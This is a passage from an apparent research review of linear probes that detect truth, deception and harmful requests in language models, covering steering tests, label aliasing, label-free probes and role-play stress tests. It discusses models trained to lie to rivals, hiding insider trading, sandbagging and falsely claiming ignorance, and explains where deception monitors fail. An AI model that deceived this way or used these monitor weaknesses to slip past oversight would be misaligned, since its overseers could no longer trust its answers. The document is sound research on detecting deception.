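2. Remove that direction from every activation, $h\leftarrow h-(v\cdot h)\,v$.
3. Repeat both steps to get more directions, each perpendicular to the earlier ones.
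4. Do the same with groups of related domains, to remove directions that only some of them share.

In the second stage, they fitted probes on each domain separately, using what was left of the activations.

The first direction from the first stage had accuracies from 0.85 on logic to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next four also worked across all domains. This makes it less likely that the joint probe merely adds up one private direction per domain. In the example with true examples at (1, 0) and (0, 1), removing (1, 1) would put the true examples of one domain exactly where the false examples of the other are, so no second direction could work for both. But if each domain has several private directions, the procedure could combine a different set of them for each direction it finds.

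The domains seem to have several truth directions. In the second stage, probes were still accurate on their own domains but stayed near chance on most others. This failure to transfer is partly by design, since the first stage had already removed what the domains shared. The remaining in-distribution accuracy is more informative, but its source is uncertain. A direction that works only on fictional statements could represent a kind of truth specific to fiction, or a dataset-specific cue, such as a pattern in how Gemini writes false statements about films. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the generated statements may contain spurious features.

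The researchers also erased all the linear information about one kind of truth and then refitted the probes. The probes for the other kinds remained accurate on their own data but now transferred to only some domains. The erasure must have removed any direction that works in every domain, so the refitted probes didn't need one to be accurate in-distribution. In the simplest set of shared directions the researchers found that could explain these results, most directions were shared by three to six domains.

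Under the shared-direction explanation, whether a probe finds a useful shared direction depends on both the task it is fitted on and the task it is tested on. A probe fitted on definitions finds enough shared structure to judge empirical facts, but it misses most of what it would need to detect sycophantic lies.

### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues tested the model's use of these directions on the smaller Llama-8B. They took 1,024 factual questions from a verified version of the SimpleQA benchmark, and paired each correct answer $a^+$ with a wrong answer $a^-$ of the same type, such as another person's name. Then they added a direction to the output of the feed-forward block at layer 15 and measured the change in

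$$\log P(a^+\mid q)-\log P(a^-\mid q).$$

Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by about 5%. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which reduced the ratio by about 7%. The effects were larger (about +0.10 and −0.11) where the model already strongly favored the correct answer, and close to zero where it favored the wrong one. The effective domain-specific directions mostly made wrong answers less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

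Ying and colleagues suggest that the model may not use the general direction, even though a probe can read it. The general direction may be a combination of domain-specific directions, and only those may affect what the model writes. However, they caution that the test, SimpleQA, asks for facts, which suits directions fitted on facts, while the general direction also contains variation related to sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one.

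The negative effect is hard to explain if the model doesn't use the direction. Adding an unused direction should change nothing, but adding this one consistently changed the answers, though slightly and unhelpfully. Steering with random directions of the same length would show how much of a 0.07 change could come from any disturbance of that size. The removal procedure also makes the domain-specific directions perpendicular to the general one, so the general direction can't be a sum of them in this test.

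How the researchers fitted the directions may also matter. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations in Llama-3.1-8B, while the difference of means was better at steering the model. The reverse was true for sycophancy. A general direction from logistic regression could therefore steer badly even if the model uses a general truth direction, because the two may point somewhat differently.

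Other attempts to improve factual answers by steering have also had little success. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) added the difference between the mean activations for correct and incorrect answers to seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. None of the six strengths tested corrected any wrong answers to trivia questions. But the intervention changed only one layer at one token, and the probes were weak, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.73. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a refusal direction changed whether the model refused, while a correctness direction had no comparable effect. The paper's explanation is that a model can always refuse, but a correct answer requires a specific fact, which a single direction can't supply.

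A vector that seems to promote truth may instead promote whichever answer was already more probable. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports this effect for a vector built to favor correct answers in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. The effect could explain why Ying and colleagues' domain-specific directions helped most where the model was already confident and correct, but it doesn't explain why their general direction did the most damage in those same cases.

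### When the model has to judge a statement

Truth directions have much larger effects when the task is to label a statement as true or false. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models two labeled statements about Spanish words, followed by a third to label. When the third statement was false, they shifted the activations at its end along a probe's direction, by the amount that would raise the probe's output from its value for an average false statement to its value for an average true one. When it was true, they shifted the activations the opposite way.

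The table shows the effect on the 13-billion-parameter model. A value of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model treated false statements as it normally treats true ones, or the other way round.

| Probe fitted on | Logistic, false to true | Mass-mean, false to true | Logistic, true to false | Mass-mean, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
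| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.54 |

Directions fitted on cities or numbers changed the model's true-or-false judgments of statements about Spanish vocabulary, which is good evidence that the model uses a direction shared by these topics. The mass-mean directions had far larger effects than the logistic ones, although both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two kinds of direction had effects of much more similar size.

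Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on Spanish words but weakened their effect on the model. The probes fitted on likely and unlikely text (last row of the table) did not reliably classify statements as true or false, yet their mass-mean direction still changed many of the model's verdicts. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true statements about Spanish words are also much more probable than false ones. A large effect shows that a direction matters to the output, but not which concept it represents.

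*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) likewise reports that, at the layer and strength that worked best, steering along mass-mean truth directions reversed almost all true/false labels, except in a Qwen model.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a model uses a general truth direction. They used the direction $t_G$ from Bürger and colleagues, which works for both affirmative and negated statements, and told Gemma-2-9B to label statements incorrectly. Removing $t_G$ from the activations changed 18.1% of the labels, compared with 0.7% for removing 16 random features from a sparse autoencoder, so a general direction can affect a model's output.

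The 16 features most closely aligned with the probe's direction changed only about 6% of the labels, while 16 features that also affected the model's output changed about 12%. Yet the first set moved the probe's score roughly three times as far as the second. Much of what this probe reads therefore has little effect on the output. When the second set changed a label, the change was nearly always from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct, so these features control a preference for one label more than they control honesty.

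Steering can also fail to show an effect because of how the test is set up. Jayabahu found no effect from steering along a direction that separated true from false perfectly, but the rate of truthful answers was already zero, so it could not have fallen further.

We can't tell from these results whether a probe will transfer. A probe reads the activations directly, so it can use information that the rest of the model ignores. And a direction that strongly affects true/false labels may still be poor at predicting the quality of essays or code.

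### How a truth direction could arise

Ravfogel and colleagues calculated how much a language model gains from tracking truth when true statements tend to appear together. Their training sequences have the form $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, with two subjects and their attributes, such as a country and its capital. With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. With many possible attributes, the gain in bits from knowing whether the first pair is true is

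$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho),$$

which is 1 when half the sequences are correct and only 0.08 when 99% are. Even at 99%, the model learned to separate true from false, though only after about 7,500 training batches, compared with 1,000 for memorizing the facts.

Falsehoods cluster at least somewhat in real text. In a collection of annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both marked definitely false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were independent.

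In the simplest version of the model, attention combines what the model has stored about the subject with what it has stored about the attribute. If $g(x)$ is the correct attribute for subject $x$, and the learned weights are balanced, the result is

$$\alpha\big(e_{g^{-1}(y)}-e_x\big)+\beta\big(u_{g(x)}-u_y\big),$$

where $e$ and $u$ are vectors for subjects and attributes. The second bracket compares the attribute that the model recalls with the one in the text, and the first does the same for the subject. For a true pair, everything cancels. For a false pair, four terms remain and make the activation longer.

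The model then scales every activation to the same length, as transformers normally do between layers. This leaves the rest of the activation larger after a true pair than after a false one, which makes true and false linearly separable and also makes the model more confident in its next prediction. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the separation disappears without the scaling step.

In this account, the truth direction mainly indicates how much to trust the preceding text, which could explain why it has little effect on isolated trivia questions. An experiment with Llama-3-8B fits this account. The model gave the correct answer a much lower probability when false sentences came before the question. Adding three times the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements tended to raise the probability again.

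The signal in the small model indicates whether a subject and an attribute belong together. Since the training data contain no negation, this could be the "close association" feature that Marks and Tegmark described rather than a general truth direction. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained on one relation at a time and left open whether a direction learned from one relation, such as languages, would work for another, such as workplaces.

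### Post-training moves sycophancy away from other kinds of truth

The geometry of truth can change after pretraining. Ying and colleagues compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and please users. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes for the four kinds of truth other than ethics had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. The AUROC was 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter chat model.

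They suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they didn't test whether reversing it reduces sycophancy. In two Qwen models, the shift appeared only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights, so it depends partly on how closely the probe fits its source data.

The difference between base and chat models may be one reason some probes did well on sycophancy in GENIES, where LLaMA-30B was a base model. Comparing a probe on a chat model with a fine-tuned head that starts from the base model would be unfair, because a difference in transfer could come from post-training rather than from how each method learns.

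## Probes that read a different property from the one intended

A probe can fail on new tasks even when the model has a suitable direction, because the training labels may fit another property equally well. Jayabahu studied a very simple case, a game in which a language model should tell an ally the true value of a secret bit (0 or 1) and tell a rival the opposite value.

### Two labels that always agree

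In one trial, the system prompt states that an access flag has the value 1. A user who claims to be an ally asks for the value and sets a code in which K means 1 and L means 0. The model should answer K. If the user claims to be a rival and nothing else changes, it should answer L. The letters and their meanings change from trial to trial.

| Speaker | True value | Value the model should report | Letter it should give |
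|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | K |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | L |

On ally trials, the true value always equals the value the model should report, so the two are perfectly aliased, as described earlier. A truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe fitted on these trials are therefore identical, and testing them on more ally trials can't distinguish them.

On rival trials, the two labels are opposites. Let $s_1$ be the probe's score on a random rival trial whose true value is 1, and $s_0$ its score on one whose true value is 0. The AUROC for truth is the chance that $s_1>s_0$. For the prescribed answer, the two trials swap labels, so its AUROC is the chance that $s_0>s_1$. If ties count as half,

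$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}+\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}}=1 .$$

This holds for any probe at any layer, because it follows from the labels alone.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied on every rival trial. A probe fitted on ally trials then had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, across three training runs. Because the prescribed answer on rival trials is always false, the same probe scores 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the true value as the label, scored 1.000 on the same rival trials, so the 0.006 doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth in its activations or had stopped representing it.

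The probe fitted on both kinds of trial can't have worked by using a weighted sum $ap+br$ of the prescribed answer and the speaker's role, where $p$ is $+1$ or $-1$ for the prescribed answer and $r$ is $+1$ for an ally and $-1$ for a rival. Ranking trials by truth requires $a>0$ for allies but $a<0$ for rivals. The activations must therefore contain information about the true value in some other form.

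Perfect aliasing doesn't always produce a reversed ranking. Two other models, based on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, learned to give rivals the same value whatever the truth was. Probes fitted on these models' ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969, respectively, on their rival trials. Even in the models where the ranking reversed at the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials was perfect at some earlier layers. The prescribed answer may dominate near the output because the model is about to write it.

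### What the mixed training leaves open

The probe fitted on both kinds of trial had 700 training examples instead of roughly 350, and Jayabahu did not compare the two methods with equal amounts of data. The experiment therefore shows that the true value remained readable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

The method also needs labeled examples in which the intended property and a rival property differ. A developer who wants to catch a model's first lie has no such examples and has to guess which other properties might match the training labels.

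The most serious limitation is that the prompt states the true value, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input. Jayabahu tested this with a version where the model must work out the value, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. In an instructed Gemma model, the probe fitted on both kinds of trial was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated value was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests the probe reads the result of a computation. But no model lied reliably in this version, and probes fitted on ally trials fell only to 0.374 in a Gemma model and 0.285 in a Qwen model. The near-complete reversal therefore appeared only in the game with a stated answer.

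A reversed ranking is weak evidence that the model lacks a general truth direction. Good transfer can also be misleading. If the truthful answer is the prescribed one in every test set, a probe for the prescribed answer will transfer perfectly and look like a truth probe.

### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often fit a new probe for each model, checkpoint or prompt and compare the scores. Differences in the scores can then come from either the activations or the fitted direction. Jayabahu separated these by giving Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts without changing its weights. Probes refitted on ally trials for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A probe fitted under one further prompt and frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000.

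Ordinary validation had not revealed the largest gap, mentioned earlier, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. The model's behavior doesn't explain the differences between refitted probes. Under two of the prompts, it lied on 80.3% and 80.5% of rival trials, but the refitted probes for those prompts scored 0.998 and 0.080.

Freezing a probe can also mislead. In one Gemma model, directions fitted on the game with a stated value scored as low as 0.282 when Jayabahu applied them to the version where the model has to work out the value, but refitted probes reached 1.000 on that version. A frozen probe tests only whether the old direction still works, so refitting is needed to test whether the same training recipe can find a direction that does.

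### Probes trained without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the label-free method in GENIES, comes from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). For each question, the probe gives a probability $p^+$ that the answer "Yes" is true and a probability $p^-$ that "No" is true. Training minimizes

$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2 .$$

The first term keeps the two probabilities consistent, and the second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

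*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved that properties other than truth also minimize this loss. If $h$ is any property of the question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether it mentions an animal, then setting $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$ makes both terms zero. The loss therefore gives no reason to expect a probe to find truth rather than another property it can read equally well. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such property or that training will find it.

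They tested the method on movie reviews, using activations from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. On the original prompts, CCS and two standard methods, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, separated positive from negative reviews well. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. The two standard methods now mostly separated the prompts by the added word, and so did many of the CCS probes, depending on their random starting weights.

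The same thing happened when the prompt included a more realistic distraction, a random opinion from a character called Alice. The methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, and almost half of the CCS probes still predicted her answers on the topic those views concerned.

Plots of the activations still showed positive and negative reviews in separate groups after the researchers accounted for the added word or Alice's opinion. The model had evidently kept the information about sentiment, but a different feature was more prominent. Labels would help here because a random word doesn't predict a review's sentiment, though they wouldn't if every positive review ended in "Banana".

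*3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation* similarly proposes using unlabeled hard questions to find several candidate predictors, then using labeled easy questions to choose the truthful one. This should work if the candidates disagree on the easy questions. If they agree there, the choice is as arbitrary as it was for the probe fitted on ally trials.

### Harmful requests recognized by their phrasing

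Probes for harmful requests are trained on labeled examples, but the harmful and harmless examples often come from collections written in different styles. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on seven language models, using a support vector machine on the last token's activation at the top layer. Accuracy was at least 98% on held-out prompts from the training collections but fell sharply on prompts from new collections. They later found similar failures with other layers and with logistic regression.

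To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers asked GPT-4o to replace the dangerous parts of harmful prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then asked it to paraphrase the harmless versions. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the probes classified correctly after training on harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless prompts from Alpaca.

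| Prompts | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Made harmless, same structure | 24.4 | 20.6 | 26.4 |
| Made harmless, then paraphrased | 82.7 | 96.0 | 99.8 |
| Original harmful prompts, judged by the model itself | 99.2 | 99.8 | 99.4 |

The probes still flagged about three quarters of the harmless prompts that kept the original structure, but few of the paraphrased ones, so their output must have depended heavily on phrasing. Paraphrasing may also have moved the text closer to Alpaca's style, which would lead the probes to classify it as harmless for another superficial reason. The probes also responded to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

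Wang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers that only count words and short phrases. Most were over 95% accurate on held-out prompts from the training collections, which shows that near-perfect accuracy on these data doesn't require understanding harm. It doesn't prove that the activation probes used the same word patterns.

A badly placed threshold can't explain all of the worst results on new data, though some look that way because each test set contains only harmful or only harmless prompts. For instance, after training on another harmful collection, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B flagged just 0.4% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench but 5.4% of the harmless prompts in a new collection, so harmless prompts were overrepresented among its highest scores.

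The last row of the table suggests that the models can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones when asked directly. Wang and colleagues agree that the weakness lies in the probes rather than in the models' understanding. They also conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, but their experiments don't establish this. Harm and phrasing varied together in all their training data, so a probe could fit the labels well without separating the two. A stronger test would add the "make a bread" prompts to the training data as harmless examples.

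### Deception probes that follow an instruction or a role

A common method for training deception probes has a similar problem. The model receives an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, followed by the same statement either way, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal". The probe learns to tell which instruction the model received. Training leaves out the statement's last five tokens so that the probe can't use whether the statement is true, which means the labels record the instruction rather than an actual lie.

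The label would be imperfect even if the model wrote its own answers. As Jayabahu points out, if a model lies at rate $d_h$ after the honest instruction and $d_d$ after the deceptive one, and both are equally common, the instruction matches actual lying at a rate of

$$\tfrac12\big[(1-d_h)+d_d\big].$$

With lying rates of 5% and 60%, the match is only 77.5%.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes of this kind on Gemma-2-9B. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of factual statements and 2.7% for the choice among three layers. They then compared instruction pairs on ten sets of deceptive and honest responses.

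| Instruction pair | Mean AUROC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.689 |
| Best single pair, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best pair for each dataset, chosen on the test data | 0.797 |

The last figure is optimistic because the choice of pair used the test labels. Even so, the right pair can matter a lot. On one dataset, where the model is pressured to contradict facts it has learned, the standard pair scored 0.374 and a pair about lying under pressure scored 0.697.

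Natarajan and colleagues conclude that there are different kinds of deception and that these probes detect the intent to deceive. The large effect of the instructions could also arise because each pair introduces its own unintended differences. In one example, a prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and the standard probe flagged a truthful answer about a known software fault as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, much as the probe fitted on ally trials followed the prescribed answer.

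Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two existing deception probes for Llama-3.3-70B, one trained on instruction pairs and the other on role-play, on text in which nobody tries to mislead anyone. Both raised false alarms on 87% to 100% of sarcastic remarks, answers in a game of "wrong answers only", and lines recited by an actor. The probes raised false alarms in fewer than 36% of cases when the model translated or paraphrased a deceptive line.

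Sarcastic answers and "wrong answers only" are false, so flagging them would be an error for a deception probe but not for a truth probe. Both the recitals and the translations contain deceptive lines from the same kind of scenario, but only the recitals usually set off the probes. Deceptive content alone therefore can't explain the alarms, and playing a part probably contributes. For a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the role-play probe had a false alarm rate of 96%, compared with 4% for the other probe.

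### A role-play test and a repaired probe

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic of these tests in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They collected 8,916 answers from three language models, which either answered as a normal assistant or played one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then tested eight earlier probes and a version of one of them adapted to chat.

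In the original data, true answers follow an ordinary assistant prompt and false answers follow a character prompt, so a probe can score well just by recognizing the prompt. To rule this out, the researchers also placed both answers after the character prompt. They added three tests that set truth against another property:

- In the likelihood test, earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the model expects another wrong answer.
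- In the belief test, the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, but doesn't tell the model to express that belief.
- In the compliance test, the wrong answer has the requested format and the correct one doesn't. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model answers either "[11]" or "(13)".

The table gives the AUROC for truth on Llama-3.3-70B for five of the earlier probes and a new one. DolusChat is a collection of truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompts.

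| Training data | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
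| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Two of the probes fell below chance once both answers followed the same prompt, so much of their earlier success must have come from the prompt. All five were bad at identifying truth on the compliance test, where truth and compliance are exact opposites. The AUROCs for the two properties again sum to one, and the DolusChat probe scored 0.032 for truth and 0.968 for compliance.

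By contrast, the probe in GENIES usually scored correct answers higher, even when the instruction was to give wrong ones. In both cases, truth and compliance had mostly agreed in training, so the labels didn't determine which one the probe would follow. That depended on other factors, such as the layer or the kind of instruction. We therefore can't predict from one test which property a probe will follow on another.

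The new probe is evidence that the training data caused many of these failures. It is a logistic regression, like the probe in the table's first row. The main change is that its training data include questions where the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer, while the labels still match the truth. The data also cover one more topic. The AUROC rose from 0.105 to 1.000 on the compliance test and from 0.885 to 0.976 on answers after the same character prompt.

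Von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to separate likelihood and compliance from truth, so perfect scores on those two tests are expected. The improvement on role-play is more informative. But other misleading properties probably remain. On the newer Gemma 4 model, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

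The role-play scores also depend on how lies are labeled. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant. A probe that follows the flat-earther's beliefs fails by this standard, even though it might accurately measure whether the character is sincere.

### More flexible probes fail in the same way

If the problem lies in the training labels, a more flexible probe shouldn't fix it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared seven types of probe on four kinds of lie, including logistic regression, the mass-mean direction, a probe that uses products of activation entries, and one that separates truth from negation. The training data included 1,000 DolusChat examples.

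In one test set, Mistral-Small-24B sometimes falsely claims not to know how to do something dangerous. On this set, five of the probe types had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19 at both depths the researchers tried. A probe trained on half of the set's labels reached 0.94 and 0.95 on the other half.

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents these denials and simple fabrications in opposite ways. The result supports only the weaker claim that the probes track some property that is negatively correlated with honesty in this test set. Lying here means claiming ignorance, so the property could be related to caution about dangerous topics. The reversal was much weaker on Gemma-2-27B, where the same five types scored 0.35 to 0.54.

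Probes trained on the test set's own labels score highly, which shows that the activations separate the two classes. Natarajan and colleagues found the same on their ten datasets, with such probes scoring at least 0.993 on nine of them. But a probe trained this way can also use cues specific to the dataset, so these scores don't prove that the activations represent honesty.

### Control tasks

A probe may also succeed by memorizing its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this and tried it on ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, then compared the results with a control task. The control task assigns each distinct word a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can learn the task only by memorizing words. They define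 selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The linear probe and the neural network probe are equally accurate, but the neural network probe's accuracy is weaker evidence about the model because that probe learns random labels almost as well. The second layer has slightly lower accuracy than the first but higher selectivity, so accounting for memorization can change which layer looks better.

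A control task for a truth probe has to assign random labels by something that recurs in the test data, such as a city or sentence template. If every statement gets its own random label, held-out accuracy will be about 50% however much the probe memorizes. Giving each city or template one random label would show how much a probe can gain by recognizing cities or templates. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to positions in a model's written reasoning, because success was more common at earlier positions. Its control probes were trained on labels shuffled among examples at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, so they read more than the position.

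A probe can score high on a control task without memorizing the labels. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting scored 74.48% on randomly assigned part-of-speech labels, although other tests in the paper suggested that it relied little on its own learning. The paper's explanation is that activations may already contain information that helps predict the random labels. Word identity is one example.

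Control tasks also can't show which of two properties a probe reads when both properties give the same labels. The probe fitted on ally trials would pass, because it predicts its real labels perfectly and can't predict random ones on new trials. Detecting the problem requires examples on which the two properties give different labels.

### Signs of each failure

Most of these failures do not show up in held-out source data. The table lists the signs of each failure and a useful next test.

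| Problem | Typical sign | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Another property has the same labels in training | Near-perfect validation, then an AUROC far below 0.5 | Score the probe against the other property and add training examples where the two disagree |
| Refitting changes the direction | Refitted scores vary widely while a frozen probe stays stable | Apply every fitted direction to the same activations |
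| An old direction no longer fits | The frozen probe fails and a refitted one works | Refit on some target tasks and test on others |
| An unsupervised probe finds a prominent feature | Results change with the random start or an irrelevant word in the prompt | Check the result against a few labels that separate the candidates |
| The probe relies on phrasing or particular words | Word counts do as well, and harmless text with the same phrasing sets off the probe | Train on pairs that differ in meaning but not in structure |
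| The probe recognizes the prompt or role | The score drops when true and false answers follow the same prompt | Use the same prompts for both classes in training |
| The probe memorizes | High accuracy on recurring random labels | Use a simpler probe or hold out whole topics |
| The activations lack a linear signal | Even a probe with ample training data from the target task stays near chance | Try other layers and token positions |

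## Experiments that steer the probe or the head away from misleading features

HARVE and SteerRM correct a reward model after training. Researchers can also intervene during training, by limiting which features a probe can use or which features fine-tuning can strengthen. If the shared-direction explanation is right, limiting a probe to general features should help it generalize, and a fine-tuned head that can't use misleading features should generalize about as well as the probe.

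### Choosing components for a deception probe

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) fitted a deception probe on 231 role-play responses, 172 deceptive and 59 honest, and tested it on three other datasets. In Insider Trading Report, a model acting as a trader either admits or hides that it used inside information. In Insider Trading Confirm, the model has already hidden this and is asked about it directly. In Sandbagging, a model follows an instruction to do badly on some tasks.

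The probe reads the average activation over the response at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Yoo and Skapars expressed these activations in terms of their first 100 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the source activations vary along them. They then searched for a small set of components that transfers well:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Try adding each remaining component in turn. Fit a probe on the source data using only the components in the set, and measure its AUROC on labeled target examples.
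3. Keep the component that raises the AUROC most.
4. Stop when no component raises it by more than 0.001.

They ran the search on four fifths of the target data and tested the result on the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth. The search kept an average of 8 to 15 components, depending on the target.

| Probe | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on source data, all dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
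| Fitted on source data, components chosen from a language model's descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Fitted on source data, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Fitted on target data, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

With target-guided selection, the probe fitted on the source performs nearly as well as one fitted on the target. Using the same number of highest-variance components did much worse on these two targets, so the gain doesn't come simply from having fewer dimensions. The ordinary probe already scored 0.874 on Insider Trading Confirm, which left little room for improvement.

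Yoo and Skapars treat the target-guided result as an upper bound, because the search uses labels that a developer facing an unfamiliar task wouldn't have. The search might also succeed without any shared concept. If the source probe's weights were random, about half of the components that separate the target classes would have the right sign by chance, and the search could keep those and drop the others. Repeating the search with shuffled source labels would show how much this matters, but the paper doesn't include that control.

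### Why the heavily weighted components don't transfer

Let $w_j$ be the source probe's weight on component $j$, and let $\delta_j$ be the difference between the component's average values for deceptive and honest target responses. The deceptive responses then lead by an average of

$$\sum_j w_j\,\delta_j .$$

A component helps only if $w_j$ and $\delta_j$ have the same sign. The table gives an invented example with four components.

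| Component | Source weight | Target difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| B | 0.5 | −4 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The contributions sum to −2, so the full probe tends to score honest responses higher. Ranking components by source weight puts A first, and ranking them by target difference puts B first, but both components do harm. The search would choose C and D. In the real data, a probe limited to the components with the largest source weights transferred about as badly as the full probe. A probe limited to the components with the largest weights in a target-fitted probe fell below chance on Sandbagging.

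Of the 15 components with the largest source weights, only one is in the set chosen for Insider Trading Report, one is in the set for Sandbagging, and none is in the set for Insider Trading Confirm. The heavily weighted ones include all of the first eight components, which have the highest variance. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show why logistic regression favors such components. Suppose we rescale every component to a variance of 1 and write $v_j$ for the probe's weight on the rescaled component. The usual penalty on large weights then becomes proportional to

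$$\sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the component's original variance. Relying on a component with a variance of 100 costs only a hundredth as much as relying equally on one with a variance of 1. If the misleading cue has high variance, the probe will tend to use it.

Whitening removes this preference by rescaling the components before fitting. It raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature in MultiNLI and may be partly necessary for the task. Their networks had already been fine-tuned on the source data, so the experiments tested new heads on fine-tuned networks rather than probes on a pretrained model.

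The components chosen for different targets also overlap little. Five appear in two of the three sets and none appears in all three, while random sets of these sizes would share about four. A single general deception direction should have produced more overlap, although if that direction is spread over many components, the search could pick different ones each time.

To select components without target data, Yoo and Skapars showed GPT-5-mini the eight source examples with the highest values on each component and the eight with the lowest. GPT-5-mini described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful that difference would be for detecting deception elsewhere. It was instructed to give low ratings to surface cues. No component scored above 6, and the researchers kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs.

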